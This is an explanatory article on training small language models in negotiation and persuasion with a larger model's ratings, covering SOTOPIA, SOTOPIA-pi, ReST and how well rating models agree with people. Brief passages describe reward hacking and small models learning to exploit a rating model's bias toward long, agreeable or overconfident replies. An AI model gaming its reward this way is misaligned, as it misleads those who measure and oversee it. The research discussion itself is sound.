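# Training small language models in social skills with a larger model's ratings

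## What it means to train a small model on a larger model's ratings

A small language model can learn to persuade, bargain and cooperate by practicing in role-played conversations that a larger model scores. "Small" here usually means 4 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The founding experiment, *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on ratings from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.

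In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model plays Samuel Anderson, a 29-year-old software developer who wants his friend Mia Davis to come on a weekend trip. The model receives a page of text with the scenario, Samuel's profile and goal, and what he knows about Mia. She is 50, runs a high school, likes routine and decides quickly, but her goal is listed as "Unknown". Samuel has already invited her, and she has declined because of commitments she cannot get out of. The model must pick an action (speak, gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave) and fill in its content. In the printed reply, Samuel says he understands, then argues that they could share the expenses and that more people would make the trip more fun.

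When the conversation ends, GPT-4 reads it and gives Samuel a goal score from 0 to 10, based on how close he came to getting what he wanted. The small model role-plays many such conversations, and its developers train it on the higher-scoring ones.

### Why there is no answer key

Samuel's reply doesn't address the commitments Mia just mentioned. Readers may disagree about whether this is pushy or warm, and the task provides no way to decide who is right.

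*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the role-play environment behind this line of work, treats social intelligence as the ability to achieve and balance several social goals at once when dealing with other people. This involves pursuing a goal with someone whose thoughts and aims are hidden, without ruining the relationship or breaking norms that both sides take for granted. Even two friends sharing a blanket need this ability, because each wants to stay warm but should leave the other some room.

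The best move also depends on who the other person is. Zhou and colleagues imagine someone who wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. An appeal to good manners may work if the partner values conformity, but with a caring partner it may be better to say how the texting feels. A seller who wants at least $3,400 for a car should ask for more if the buyer opens high, and should defend the price or threaten to walk away if the buyer opens low. Because the same reply can work with one person and fail with another, and it may take several turns to find out which, nobody can write down the correct replies beforehand.

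In mathematics, by contrast, a model can attempt a problem many times while a program keeps the attempts that reach the known answer. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) used this kind of check to train models in mathematics and coding. *Re-ReST* (2024), which trains language agents on their own improved attempts, also assumes ground-truth feedback, and its conclusion acknowledges that broader tasks may not provide it. Some mathematical solutions can be checked even without a stored answer. *RLSR* (2025) had models grade their own solutions to number puzzles and integration problems, relying on the fact that checking a solution is easier than finding one. An integral, for example, can be checked by differentiating it. No comparable check exists for a friendship, so training has to use a rating instead of a known answer.

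### Policies, rewards and fine-tuning

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number that scores the result (the *reward*), and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*.

For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given a context $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole reply $y$ is the product of these:

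$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)$$

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples, adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the replies in those examples more probable.

Ratings enter as a filter. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, wrote the idea in a form that, with ordinary fine-tuning as the training step, comes to minimizing

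$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[F(x,y)\cdot(-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x))\big]$$

where $F$ equals 1 if the reward for $y$ exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. Examples below the threshold drop out. In Samuel's case $x$ is everything the model can see at his turn and $y$ is his reply. The reward is the goal score from the *rating model*, the model that reads and scores conversations (many papers call it an LLM judge or evaluator). GPT-4 scores each character's performance over the conversation as a whole, so every reply Samuel makes inherits the same number.

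Two training methods fit this formula, and they differ in who wrote $y$. In *behavior cloning*, the small model learns to reproduce what a larger, more capable *expert model* said. Wang and colleagues used transcripts of conversations between two characters played by GPT-4. In *self-reinforcement*, the small model plays both characters and learns from its own most highly rated conversations. Behavior cloning can teach moves that the small model would never have found by itself, but it needs transcripts from a better model, which cost money and may not exist. Self-reinforcement doesn't need those transcripts, but filtering can only select things the small model already does some of the time.

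Wang and colleagues class self-reinforcement as *offline* reinforcement learning because the set of conversations is fixed by the time training starts. *Online* methods, the best known of which is proximal policy optimization (PPO), keep drawing new outputs from the model as it changes and scoring them, so they need far more ratings. Self-reinforcement also filters out bad conversations, so the model learns nothing from them, whereas PPO and related methods compare each reward with an expected value and make outputs that fall below it less likely.

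### What the larger model can supply

An expert model can provide example conversations for the small model to copy, rate whole conversations, or give feedback on single utterances or even single tokens. The small model can learn much more from some of these than from others.

An example shows the small model an expert's wording at every turn, so the model picks up the expert's habits along with its skill. A rating lets the small model keep its own wording but carries very little information. SOTOPIA conversations can last up to 20 turns, and a goal score of 8 at the end doesn't show whether Mia changed her mind because of the shared expenses or because of something Samuel said five turns later.

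Feedback on single utterances would answer that question, if a model could give it reliably. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a method called RELC, in which a critic model scores intermediate steps because one reward at the end is too sparse. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has a model judge mathematical reasoning step by step. Utterances are harder to judge in isolation than steps in a calculation, because a concession that looks weak in the third turn of a negotiation may be what wins it in the tenth. In *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4 supplied example conversations and rated whole conversations, but gave no feedback on single utterances.

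### Self-generated but not self-rated

In Wang and colleagues' self-reinforcement experiment, Mistral-7B generated the conversations and GPT-4 rated all of them. The name "self-reinforcement" can therefore be misleading, as can their definition of it as a method that "generates and evaluates its own interactions". A model scored its own conversations only in the behavior cloning part of the training, where GPT-4 decided which GPT-4 transcripts were good enough to copy.

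Some models do rate themselves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B, which is ten times the size of Mistral-7B, answer instructions, score its own answers, and train on pairs of better and worse ones. After three rounds, it outperformed an earlier version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions, and was also better at scoring answers. The improvement in scoring is the main argument for the approach, because a separate, frozen reward model (a model trained to predict ratings) cannot improve along with the model it supervises.

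| Method | Who writes the training text | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Self-reinforcement (Wang and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 |
| Self-rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | Llama 2 70B | The same Llama 2 70B |
| Self-training on mathematics (*Beyond Human Data*) | The model in training | A check for correctness |

*LLMs-as-Judges* warns that when a model rates its own outputs, it is hard to ensure that the rewards are accurate. For social tasks, the problem was more basic. When Zhou and colleagues tried models other than GPT-4 as raters in a pilot study, none gave a meaningful evaluation. Those were 2023 models, and stronger small models may now do better, but the finding makes it easy to see why Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 for the scores.

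A small model trained on a larger model's ratings also learns the larger model's preferences. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback the reverse. Human raters disagree with one another, so some of their errors cancel out when their ratings are averaged. A single rating model is consistent, so if it favors long, agreeable speeches, it will reward them every time and the small model will learn to make them.

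### Where the method came from

Wang and colleagues take the term "self-reinforcement" from a 1976 article by the psychologist Albert Bandura. According to a McGraw Hill outline of Bandura's theory, people observe their own performance, judge it against standards that come partly from outside, and reward or punish themselves accordingly. In the machine version, the larger model does the judging, so that comes from outside too.

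*Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes the nearest early relative in computer science, an algorithm for video games. The agent stored its past play and learned to imitate its own actions, but only where the return $R$ had beaten its own estimate $V$ of what to expect. The training signal was proportional to $\max(R - V, 0)$, so the agent learned nothing from worse-than-expected play. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a standard agent sometimes picked up a key, which earns a small reward, but not consistently enough to learn to open the door. The self-imitating agent quickly learned to fetch the key every time and so reached the door. The paper also warns that repeating actions that earn an easy, nearby reward can hurt when they don't lead to further rewards. These agents learned from a game score, which is less open to dispute than a larger model's ratings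 of social skills.

Training on a language model's ratings began with reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced people's labels for harmful responses with a model's own comparisons. The model read two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one according to a principle drawn from a written list of about ten. A second model learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward. People still labeled helpfulness, and crowdworkers, rather than the feedback model, compared the finished assistants. The approach spread because it is cheap, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it as a major trend that performs about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better. The GRAPE overview relays the criticism that many of the gains may come simply from using a much stronger model as the critic. This is hardly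 an objection when a 7-billion-parameter model learns from GPT-4, since the method is meant to use a stronger critic.

The filtering recipe took shape in 2023 with *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning) by Dong, Xiong and colleagues, which sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned the model on the kept responses, and repeated the process. The reward model was smaller than the model it trained, with 3 billion parameters against 7 billion, and it agreed with people's choices in about 75% of held-out comparisons. Its errors in the rest can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the trained model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The risk remains even when the rating model is given the correct answer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weaker rating models may still accept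 very long wrong answers to factual questions, and so mislead the model in training.

Wang and colleagues name reinforced self-training (ReST) as the method closest to their own. ReST, developed by Gulcehre and colleagues, generates a large batch of outputs, then fine-tunes the model several times on those whose reward is above a threshold, which is raised each time. Gulcehre and colleagues tested it on machine translation. On one German-to-English test, the average reward was 70.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, 77.8 after one batch of ReST and 83.1 after a second. Human raters also preferred the ReST translations to the baseline, but they ranked the versions of ReST differently from the reward model. The version they scored highest used only one batch, although the reward kept rising after that.

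*SOTOPIA-π* applied this method to whole conversations instead of single translations. GPT-4 provided the reward and also evaluated the result, as did human raters on a smaller sample. A higher score from GPT-4 may therefore mean that the small model has become better at dealing with people, or only that it has become better at producing what GPT-4 rates highly. The human ratings improved less than GPT-4's did.

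## Setting the social tasks and the scoring

A goal score depends on the task's characters, what each one wants and how much they know about each other. The training experiments take their task format and scoring from SOTOPIA, so the skills a small model learns depend heavily on how SOTOPIA defines a social situation and success.

### Building a task

A SOTOPIA task combines a scenario, two characters and a goal for each. Both characters know the scenario, but each knows only their own goal. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, one character is selling an antique chair on a patio for $100 and the other is interested in it. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90.

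The characters come from a pool of 40, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers corrected. Each has a name, age, gender, occupation, personality traits, moral and personal values and a decision-making style, plus one piece of public information and one secret.

The relationship between the two characters limits who can appear in a scenario (a family dinner needs relatives) and determines how much of each other's profile they can see. Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and strangers see nothing. Samuel was Mia's friend, so he knew her age, job and habits. He didn't know her goal, because SOTOPIA hides goals in every relationship.

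There are 90 scenarios. For 60 of them, GPT-4 expanded short situations from existing datasets about social norms, everyday common sense and dividing items. The other 30 fill templates with data from Craigslist price negotiations and from a game in which two people look for a mutual friend. In the Craigslist scenarios, the seller's target is the listed price divided by one plus a random markup, so a listed price of $100 and a markup of 11% give a target of about $90. The goal also mentions a penalty for missing the target by a lot and a bonus for beating it, so success is a matter of degree. Zhou and colleagues checked every generated scenario by hand and discarded 10% before arriving at the final 90. They then matched each scenario with five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

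### Holding the conversation

The characters take turns, and on each turn they choose from the same five actions as Samuel: speaking, gesturing, doing something physical (such as calling the police), staying silent or leaving.

The conversation ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose because people can normally finish within it. Models don't always finish in that many turns. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-Flash, a recent Alibaba model, on SOTOPIA's hardest tasks with its reasoning mode on. The model was the one that left in 52% of the conversations, and 24% reached the turn limit.

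Formally, SOTOPIA is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of several players who act in turn or together while each sees only part of the situation:

$$\langle N, S, A, O, T, \Omega, R \rangle$$

Here $N = 2$ is the number of players. $S$ is the set of possible states, where a state consists of the task and everything the characters have said and done so far. $A$ is the set of actions, and $O$ is the set of observations a player can receive. The transition function $T$ gives the next state, which in SOTOPIA is the old state with the latest action added to the history. The observation function $\Omega$ gives each player the state without the other character's goal and, depending on the relationship, without some or all of the other character's profile. The context $x$ in the fine-tuning formula is one such observation. $R$ is the reward function.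 In the standard framework it returns a single number that all players share. Zhou and colleagues extended it to return seven numbers for each player, which the rating model supplies.

### Scoring on seven dimensions

The scoring scheme is called SOTOPIA-Eval. For each character and each dimension, the rating model writes its reasoning and then gives a whole-number score.

Suppose the buyer of the chair opens at $70, admits halfway through hoping to pay $80, and finally agrees to $85. The last column of the table gives made-up but plausible ratings for the buyer.

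| Dimension | Range | What the rating covers | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 8 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behavior is natural and fits the profile | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information the character gained | 3 |
| Relationship | -5 to 5 | Whether the relationship and the character's reputation got better or worse | 1 |
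| Financial and material benefits | -5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost, now or in the long run | 2 |
| Secrets | -10 to 0 | Whether the character let slip a secret or a hidden intention | -2 |
| Social rules | -10 to 0 | Whether the character broke norms or laws | 0 |

The overall score is the plain mean:

$$\frac{8+9+3+1+2-2+0}{7} = \frac{21}{7} = 3$$

A goal score of 8 for a buyer who paid $5 too much is in line with actual ratings. In one of the hard tasks, a buyer wants a tile for about $14. Chen and colleagues looked at ten conversations in which the buyer opened lower and paid between $14.50 and $16; the goal scores averaged 8.0 for one model and 8.2 for the other. Two buyers who opened low and then walked away got 3. The rating model evidently scores a near miss as mostly a success and a failed deal as mostly a failure, which encourages a model in training to close the deal.

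In the chair task, the two characters cannot both fully reach their goals, however skilled they are, because no price is both at most $80 and at least $90.

### Reading the overall score

Scores for secrets and social rules go no higher than 0 because Zhou and colleagues regard discretion and decent behavior as a baseline that earns a character no credit. For relationship and financial benefit, 0 means no change. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) states that the overall score is the average of the seven raw ratings, without rescaling, and uses this score only to supplement the goal score.

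Mixing the ranges this way produces an odd scale. A perfect character gets 10 on three dimensions, 5 on two and 0 on two, so the highest possible overall score is

$$\frac{3 \times 10 + 2 \times 5 + 2 \times 0}{7} = \frac{40}{7} \approx 5.71$$

The lowest possible overall score is $-30/7$, or about $-4.29$. Each of the seven dimensions spans ten points, so all have equal weight and the overall scale is also ten points wide. Adding 4.29 to an overall score converts it to a scale from 0 to 10. The buyer's 3 becomes 7.3, which is a fairly good result. Qwen3.8-Flash's overall average of 3.70 on the hard tasks becomes 8.0, close to its average of 8.19 for goal.

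With equal weights, a point gained on one dimension can also make up for a point lost on any other. If the buyer had kept quiet about the $80, the overall score would have been $23/7$, or 3.29. Two more points for either goal or knowledge would have had the same effect, and the buyer might have earned the knowledge points just by asking more about the chair. Training a small model on the overall score therefore rewards two points for knowledge as much as two points for a better deal.

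Scores on some dimensions hardly vary between models. Averaged over different partners, GPT-4 scored -0.14 on secrets and -0.07 on social rules in 2023, while MPT-30b-chat, the weakest model that Zhou and colleagues tested, scored -0.07 and -0.09. Averaging all seven dimensions gives overall scores of 3.31 for GPT-4 and 1.87 for MPT-30b-chat. Goal and believability account for about two-thirds of the difference. A model could start leaking secrets in a small share of its conversations without much effect on its overall score.

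### Choosing the hard tasks

To find the hardest tasks, Zhou and colleagues estimated the best score any of the models might get on each task (the average plus three standard deviations) and the worst score GPT-4 might get (its average minus three standard deviations), keeping both within the allowed range. They picked the 20 tasks with the largest gap and named them SOTOPIA-hard. A good result looks possible on these tasks, but GPT-4 could not be relied on to get it. Most were also difficult for the other models.

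Later papers use the same name for a larger set. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 14 scenarios, and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) counts 70 tasks, which is consistent with five pairs of characters per scenario. Scores on the 70 tasks are not strictly comparable with scores on the 20.

One of the hard scenarios is an invitation to a weekend trip, much like Samuel's. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues examined, the other character never accepted, whichever model did the inviting. The best result was a concrete plan for a later trip. Qwen3.8-Flash got one in 6 of 15 conversations when it talked in the usual way, and in 13 of 15 when it talked through the interface it normally uses to operate software tools, which lets it keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn. Over all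 the hard tasks, this change raised its goal score from 8.19 to 8.66 without any further training, so a gain of about half a point can come from the set-up alone.

### The partner's share of the score

A character's score also depends on the partner model, the model that plays the other character. Zhou and colleagues found that weak partners lowered good models' scores. In one conversation, the characters played by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat were supposed to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama's character kept failing to answer the question. GPT-4's character pointed this out and tried to return to the subject, but both characters failed. Most SOTOPIA scenarios need some cooperation, and a character can't cooperate with a partner who doesn't respond.

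The 2026 *SocialRL* experiments by Wang and colleagues complicate this. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a reference, and it received these goal scores with four different partners:

| Partner model | All 90 scenarios | SOTOPIA-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.87 | 8.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.88 | 8.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 8.67 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.22 | 6.95 |

Here GPT-5.5's score dropped the most with the strongest partner, by nearly two points on the hard tasks. The likely explanation is that small models can now hold a conversation but concede too easily, which makes the other side look skillful. A partner that can't follow the conversation, by contrast, ruins it for both sides.

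A goal score depends on both models in the conversation, so comparing a model before and after training requires the same partner both times. *Enhancing Social Intelligence* uses GPT-4o as the fixed partner and runs every task twice so that each side speaks first once.

### People and models on the hard tasks

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues had people play the 20 hard tasks, 40 times with GPT-4 and 20 times with each other. The players didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model. GPT-4 also served as the rating model. Its goal scores averaged 4.85 for GPT-4 playing with people, 5.95 for people playing with GPT-4, and 6.15 for people playing with each other. Both human averages were higher than GPT-4's by a statistically significant margin. Human raters saw a similar pattern.

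People also used fewer words per turn than GPT-4 (16.8 against 45.5) and bargained better. When GPT-4 was a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened at $454, so raising its offer at all would take it above the target. People opened at $400 and often closed below $454. People were also more stubborn. When two characters had to agree on what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for what they wanted.

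Most of this would not be visible in the overall score, which is 2.59 for GPT-4 and 2.68 for the people who played with it. That is a difference of 0.09, compared with 1.10 for the goal scores. The people lost 0.60 on social rules, where GPT-4 lost nothing, and averaging over seven dimensions shrank the remaining difference.

Current models score much higher. GPT-5.5 has an average goal score of 7.99 on SOTOPIA-hard and 8.66 on all scenarios across its four partners. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, tested thirteen models on situations adapted from SOTOPIA, with Qwen3-8B as the partner. GPT-6 Astra had the highest goal score, 9.75, and every other model scored above 9 except Qwen3-8B, which scored 7.47. Strong models therefore have little room left to differ on the goal score, though small models still have some room to improve.

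These figures are also well above what people scored in 2023, but the rating model has changed since then, and the choice of rating model can affect scores as much as the choice of player. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) gave identical conversations to three rating models. On the hard tasks, the same trained model got a goal score of 4.37 from DeepSeek-v4-pro, 4.31 from GLM-5.2 and 3.17 from Kimi K2.6. The spread of 1.2 points is about as large as the gap between GPT-4 and people in 2023. The same training method scored highest with all three rating models, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between papers. The next section covers how well rating models agree with people.

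A high goal score may also not match what happened in the conversation. Kang and colleagues wrote tasks in which a program can check whether the characters' agreed plan would work given both sides' private constraints, and a rating model checks whether the conversation supports that plan. Of the conversations with a goal score of 8 or more, 36% failed. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but passed both checks on only 52% of tasks, compared with 83% for Gemini.

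### Longer acquaintances and larger casts

SOTOPIA's characters talk only once, so they don't need some social skills, such as dealing with a reputation for driving hard bargains or remembering what a friend said last month.

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) puts the same pair of characters through 40 conversations in a row. Earlier conversations can affect later ones. For example, a character who raises money for charities may find that a friend who gave last time is less willing to give again. The models received either full transcripts of the earlier conversations or a 200- to 300-word summary of each, covering what happened, which negotiating techniques the characters used and what they learned about each other.

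Goel and Zhu scored only goal and believability. Late in a chain, GPT-4, the rating model, missed obvious lapses in believability, so they gave it a checklist of eight, including repeating sentences, imitating the other character and announcing one's private goal. Each lapse deducts five points, down to a minimum of 0, so two lapses reduce a perfect score to 0.

With full transcripts, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1 all got worse on both scores as the chain went on. They confused their own character with the other one and pursued goals from earlier scenarios. Replacing the transcripts with summaries largely fixed this, and GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 kept near-perfect scores. But a model could do well on most of these scenarios without remembering anything, so Goel and Zhu wrote five more that did require memory. The models' goal scores fell sharply on these, while people's held steady. The models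 date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The more lasting lesson for training is that a small model can score very well in single conversations and still do poorly over a long series of them.

*AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) took situations from film and television scripts and replaced the characters with blank slots. It then filled each of the 245 resulting templates with five different casts, giving 1,225 scenarios. A scenario can have more than two characters, each with several goals, and some characters have private information that the others should work out without asking. After an opening greeting, the characters speak in random order for about 15 turns. Models almost never recognized the original script, so they probably weren't reciting remembered plots.

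Mou and colleagues score each goal as either achieved or not. They collect judgments from the character's own model, the other characters and three outside models, and they trust the outside models' majority vote most. The results show why self-assessment would make a poor reward for a small model. Llama-2-7b rated 83% of its own goals as achieved, compared with 56% by majority vote. For Mistral-7B, from the same family as the model that Wang, Yu and colleagues trained in *SOTOPIA-π*, the figures were 95% and 82%.

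AgentSense uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a character worked out the others' private information. GPT-4o answered 77% correctly after the conversations, but on a sample of 100 questions it got 62% right before anyone had spoken, so most of its score came from guessing from the scenario. The results on goals are more useful here, and they show that models did best at cooperation and managing relationships. They did worst at competition and resolving conflicts, where they also overestimated their own performance. Because AgentSense takes its situations from scripts and is independent of SOTOPIA, later work has used it to test whether trained models can use their skills in unfamiliar settings.

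## Checking the rating model against people

People are too slow to supply the reward. A training run in Wang and colleagues' *SocialRL* generates four conversations for each of 265 scenes in each of 100 rounds, or about 106,000 in total. Zhou and colleagues' annotators needed 10 to 15 minutes per conversation, so one person would need more than 17,000 hours to rate them all once. A rating model therefore supplies the reward, and people score a small sample of conversations to show how far its ratings can be trusted.

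### Correlation, bias and the right conversations

The usual measure is the correlation between the rating model's scores $m_i$ and people's scores $h_i$ for the same conversations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2\,\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Average bias is calculated separately, as the mean of $m_i - h_i$.

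The formula subtracts each rater's own average, so adding a constant to all of one rater's scores doesn't change $r$. For example, if people give four conversations goal scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the rating model gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1 even though every model score is two points too high.

Whether the rating model's generosity does harm depends on how the training uses the scores. Developers who keep every conversation rated 7 or higher would keep three of the four using the model's ratings, but only one using people's. Developers who keep the better half would keep the same two with either set of ratings. A constant bias also cancels out when they compare a small model before and after training. But if people gave a fifth conversation a 9, the rating model could only give it a 10, the same score it gave the conversation that people rated 8.

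A bias in the rating model toward certain kinds of conversation, such as long and agreeable ones, is more dangerous because the small model learns to produce them. People therefore need to check the ratings on conversations like the small model's, including those it produces after training has changed how it writes.

### SOTOPIA's original check

Zhou and colleagues sampled about 200 conversations (222 according to their appendix, 42 of them with human players). Annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored both characters on all seven dimensions and gave reasons. Of 235 workers, 43 passed vetting based on how their ratings compared with reference ratings and on the quality of their reasons. Two annotators read each conversation without knowing which players were human, and the average of their scores became the human score. GPT-4 received the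 same instructions.

The annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.503, where 0 is the agreement expected from random scoring and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues merged the 11 possible scores into five bands before calculating it. Random scorers would choose the same band 20% of the time, and a kappa of 0.503 means the annotators did so about 60% of the time. The human score is an average of two opinions that often differed, which limits how closely any rating model could match it.

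These are the correlations between GPT-4's scores and the human scores:

| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | not given |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common. For model-played characters, this is about half for goal and only 5% for secrets. The correlations also depend on which conversations are rated. When people played the characters (second column), the correlation for financial benefits fell by almost half and those for three other dimensions also fell, even though the rating model and instructions were the same.

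The low figures for secrets and social rules are hard to interpret because most characters keep their secrets and break no rules, so the figures depend on a few conversations. In *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of characters with changing emotions, the human-rated sample had so few violations of social rules that agreement figures for that dimension were meaningless. But SOTOPIA also provides evidence of a real fault in GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4's scores usually fell within the range of the annotators' scores, but on these two dimensions they were often higher. GPT-4 apparently missed leaks and rule violations that people noticed, or penalized them less.

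Overall, more than 74% of the rating model's scores were within one standard deviation of the human score. When it disagreed with people, its score was more likely to be too high than too low.

Errors in the reward affect the small model's training, so it makes sense to reward the dimension on which GPT-4 and people agree best. That was goal, the only dimension on which Zhou and colleagues accepted GPT-4 as a substitute for people whether a model or a person played the character. They also suggested using the automatic ratings as training rewards. *SOTOPIA-π* then trained on the goal score, and *SocialRL* also rewards success at the end of a conversation. But the original check used conversations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open models from 2023, none of them trained on GPT-4's ratings. Agreement fell after a small model was trained on those ratings.

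### Close agreement on outcomes

For *SocialRL*, Wang and colleagues had three annotators score 100 conversations independently and compared the averages with the automatic scores. The correlations were 0.930 for goal and 0.946 for the change in the relationship, compared with 0.71 and 0.56 for GPT-4.

Rating models have improved since 2023, but the rating question in *SocialRL* is also easier. SOTOPIA's goal score gives partial credit. The goal prompt printed with *SocialRL* allows only 0 or 1, and a 1 requires a quote in which the other character confirms the goal. "That sounds nice", with no concrete agreement, counts as a failure. If people also answered yes or no, and half the conversations were successes, a correlation of 0.930 would mean that the model and people disagreed on only three or four conversations in 100.

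Single utterances were somewhat harder to rate. For these, the rating model, Qwen3.5-35B, writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities, such as whether the reply advances the goal or suits the other character's feelings. The score for each quality is the share of its criteria that the utterance passes. Over 497 utterances, the correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.816.

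The description of the audit doesn't give the average difference between automatic and human scores, so the judge could still be consistently too generous. It also omits how well the annotators agreed with one another and whether the conversations came from before or after training.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) also reports high agreement, but with game results instead of human opinion. It is a collection of 22 games, including Werewolf, bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma, and the rules of each game decide who did better. Qwen3.8-27B read the transcripts and scored every player on SOTOPIA-Eval's seven dimensions. Across all 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same competitive game with different results, it gave the more successful player the higher overall score in 92.5% of pairs, counting a tie as half.

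Random scores would have reached 50%, but the transcripts showed the judge how each game ended, so it didn't need much insight into the play to score the winner higher. Leaving out the goal dimension lowered the figure from 92.5% to 81.0%. Even that may overstate the judge's ability, since knowing the result can affect how it rates everything else. The 92.5% shows that the judge can turn a visible outcome into a sensible score, which is useful for rewarding goals, but it is little evidence that the judge could recognize good play without the result.

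### Poor agreement on competing replies

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), from a separate team at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, found much worse results. The team paid people to compare replies written by different models. In one scenario, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is being reorganized and Jamie has been answering emails at 2 a.m. Two models each write Alex's next reply and the private thoughts behind it. Annotators decide whether reply A is better, reply B is better, both are good or both are poor. Alex has no stated goal, so a judge can't pick the better reply by looking for a sentence that achieves it.

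To test model judges, the team had three experts label and cross-check 152 such pairs. The team then gave each pair to a randomly chosen annotator and to four models. The table shows how often each evaluator chose the experts' label, and how often its written reasons were close enough to the experts' to count as a match.

| Evaluator | Same label | Matching reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 83.6% | 76.3% |
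| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-max | 42.8% | 25.0% |

In whole numbers, people got 127 of the 152 labels right and the models got between 65 and 68, so the differences among the models are too small to matter. Guessing at random among four labels would give 25%. A judge that always answered "B" might do as well as these models, however, because B received 43.6% of the votes in the full dataset. (The proportion could be different in the 152 pairs.)

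In the full dataset, all three annotators agreed on 39.2% of pairs and two of the three agreed on another 52.5%, so two annotators chosen at random would agree about 57% of the time. The cross-checked pairs were presumably clearer cases. That makes the models' results look worse, because they did poorly on pairs where people mostly agreed. Stronger models have come out since and may have narrowed the gap.

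### Why the results differ

The percentages and correlations are not on a common scale. A model that answers "both are good" where the experts slightly prefer A gets no credit in *Social Arena*, while a score that is one point off hardly affects a correlation. The larger difference is in what the judges had to decide. The transcript usually shows whether a buyer agreed to a price or who survived a game of Werewolf. But deciding which of two sensible replies would do more for Jamie means judging feelings and consequences that the text doesn't show. Under the *Social Arena* guidelines, annotators should mark down a compromise that solves the problem today but makes the character look weak in the long run.

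The range of quality in the sample matters too. Suppose a rating model reports the human score plus a random error, and the two are independent. If $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the human scores and $\sigma_e$ that of the error, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

A rating model with an error of 1 point has a correlation of 0.89 with people's ratings when the conversations range from hopeless to excellent ($\sigma_h = 2$). If all the conversations are competent and differ by only half a point ($\sigma_h = 0.5$), the same error gives a correlation of 0.45. Training often involves the narrower range because it chooses among several attempts by one small model at the same task. The range narrows further as the small model stops making obvious mistakes.

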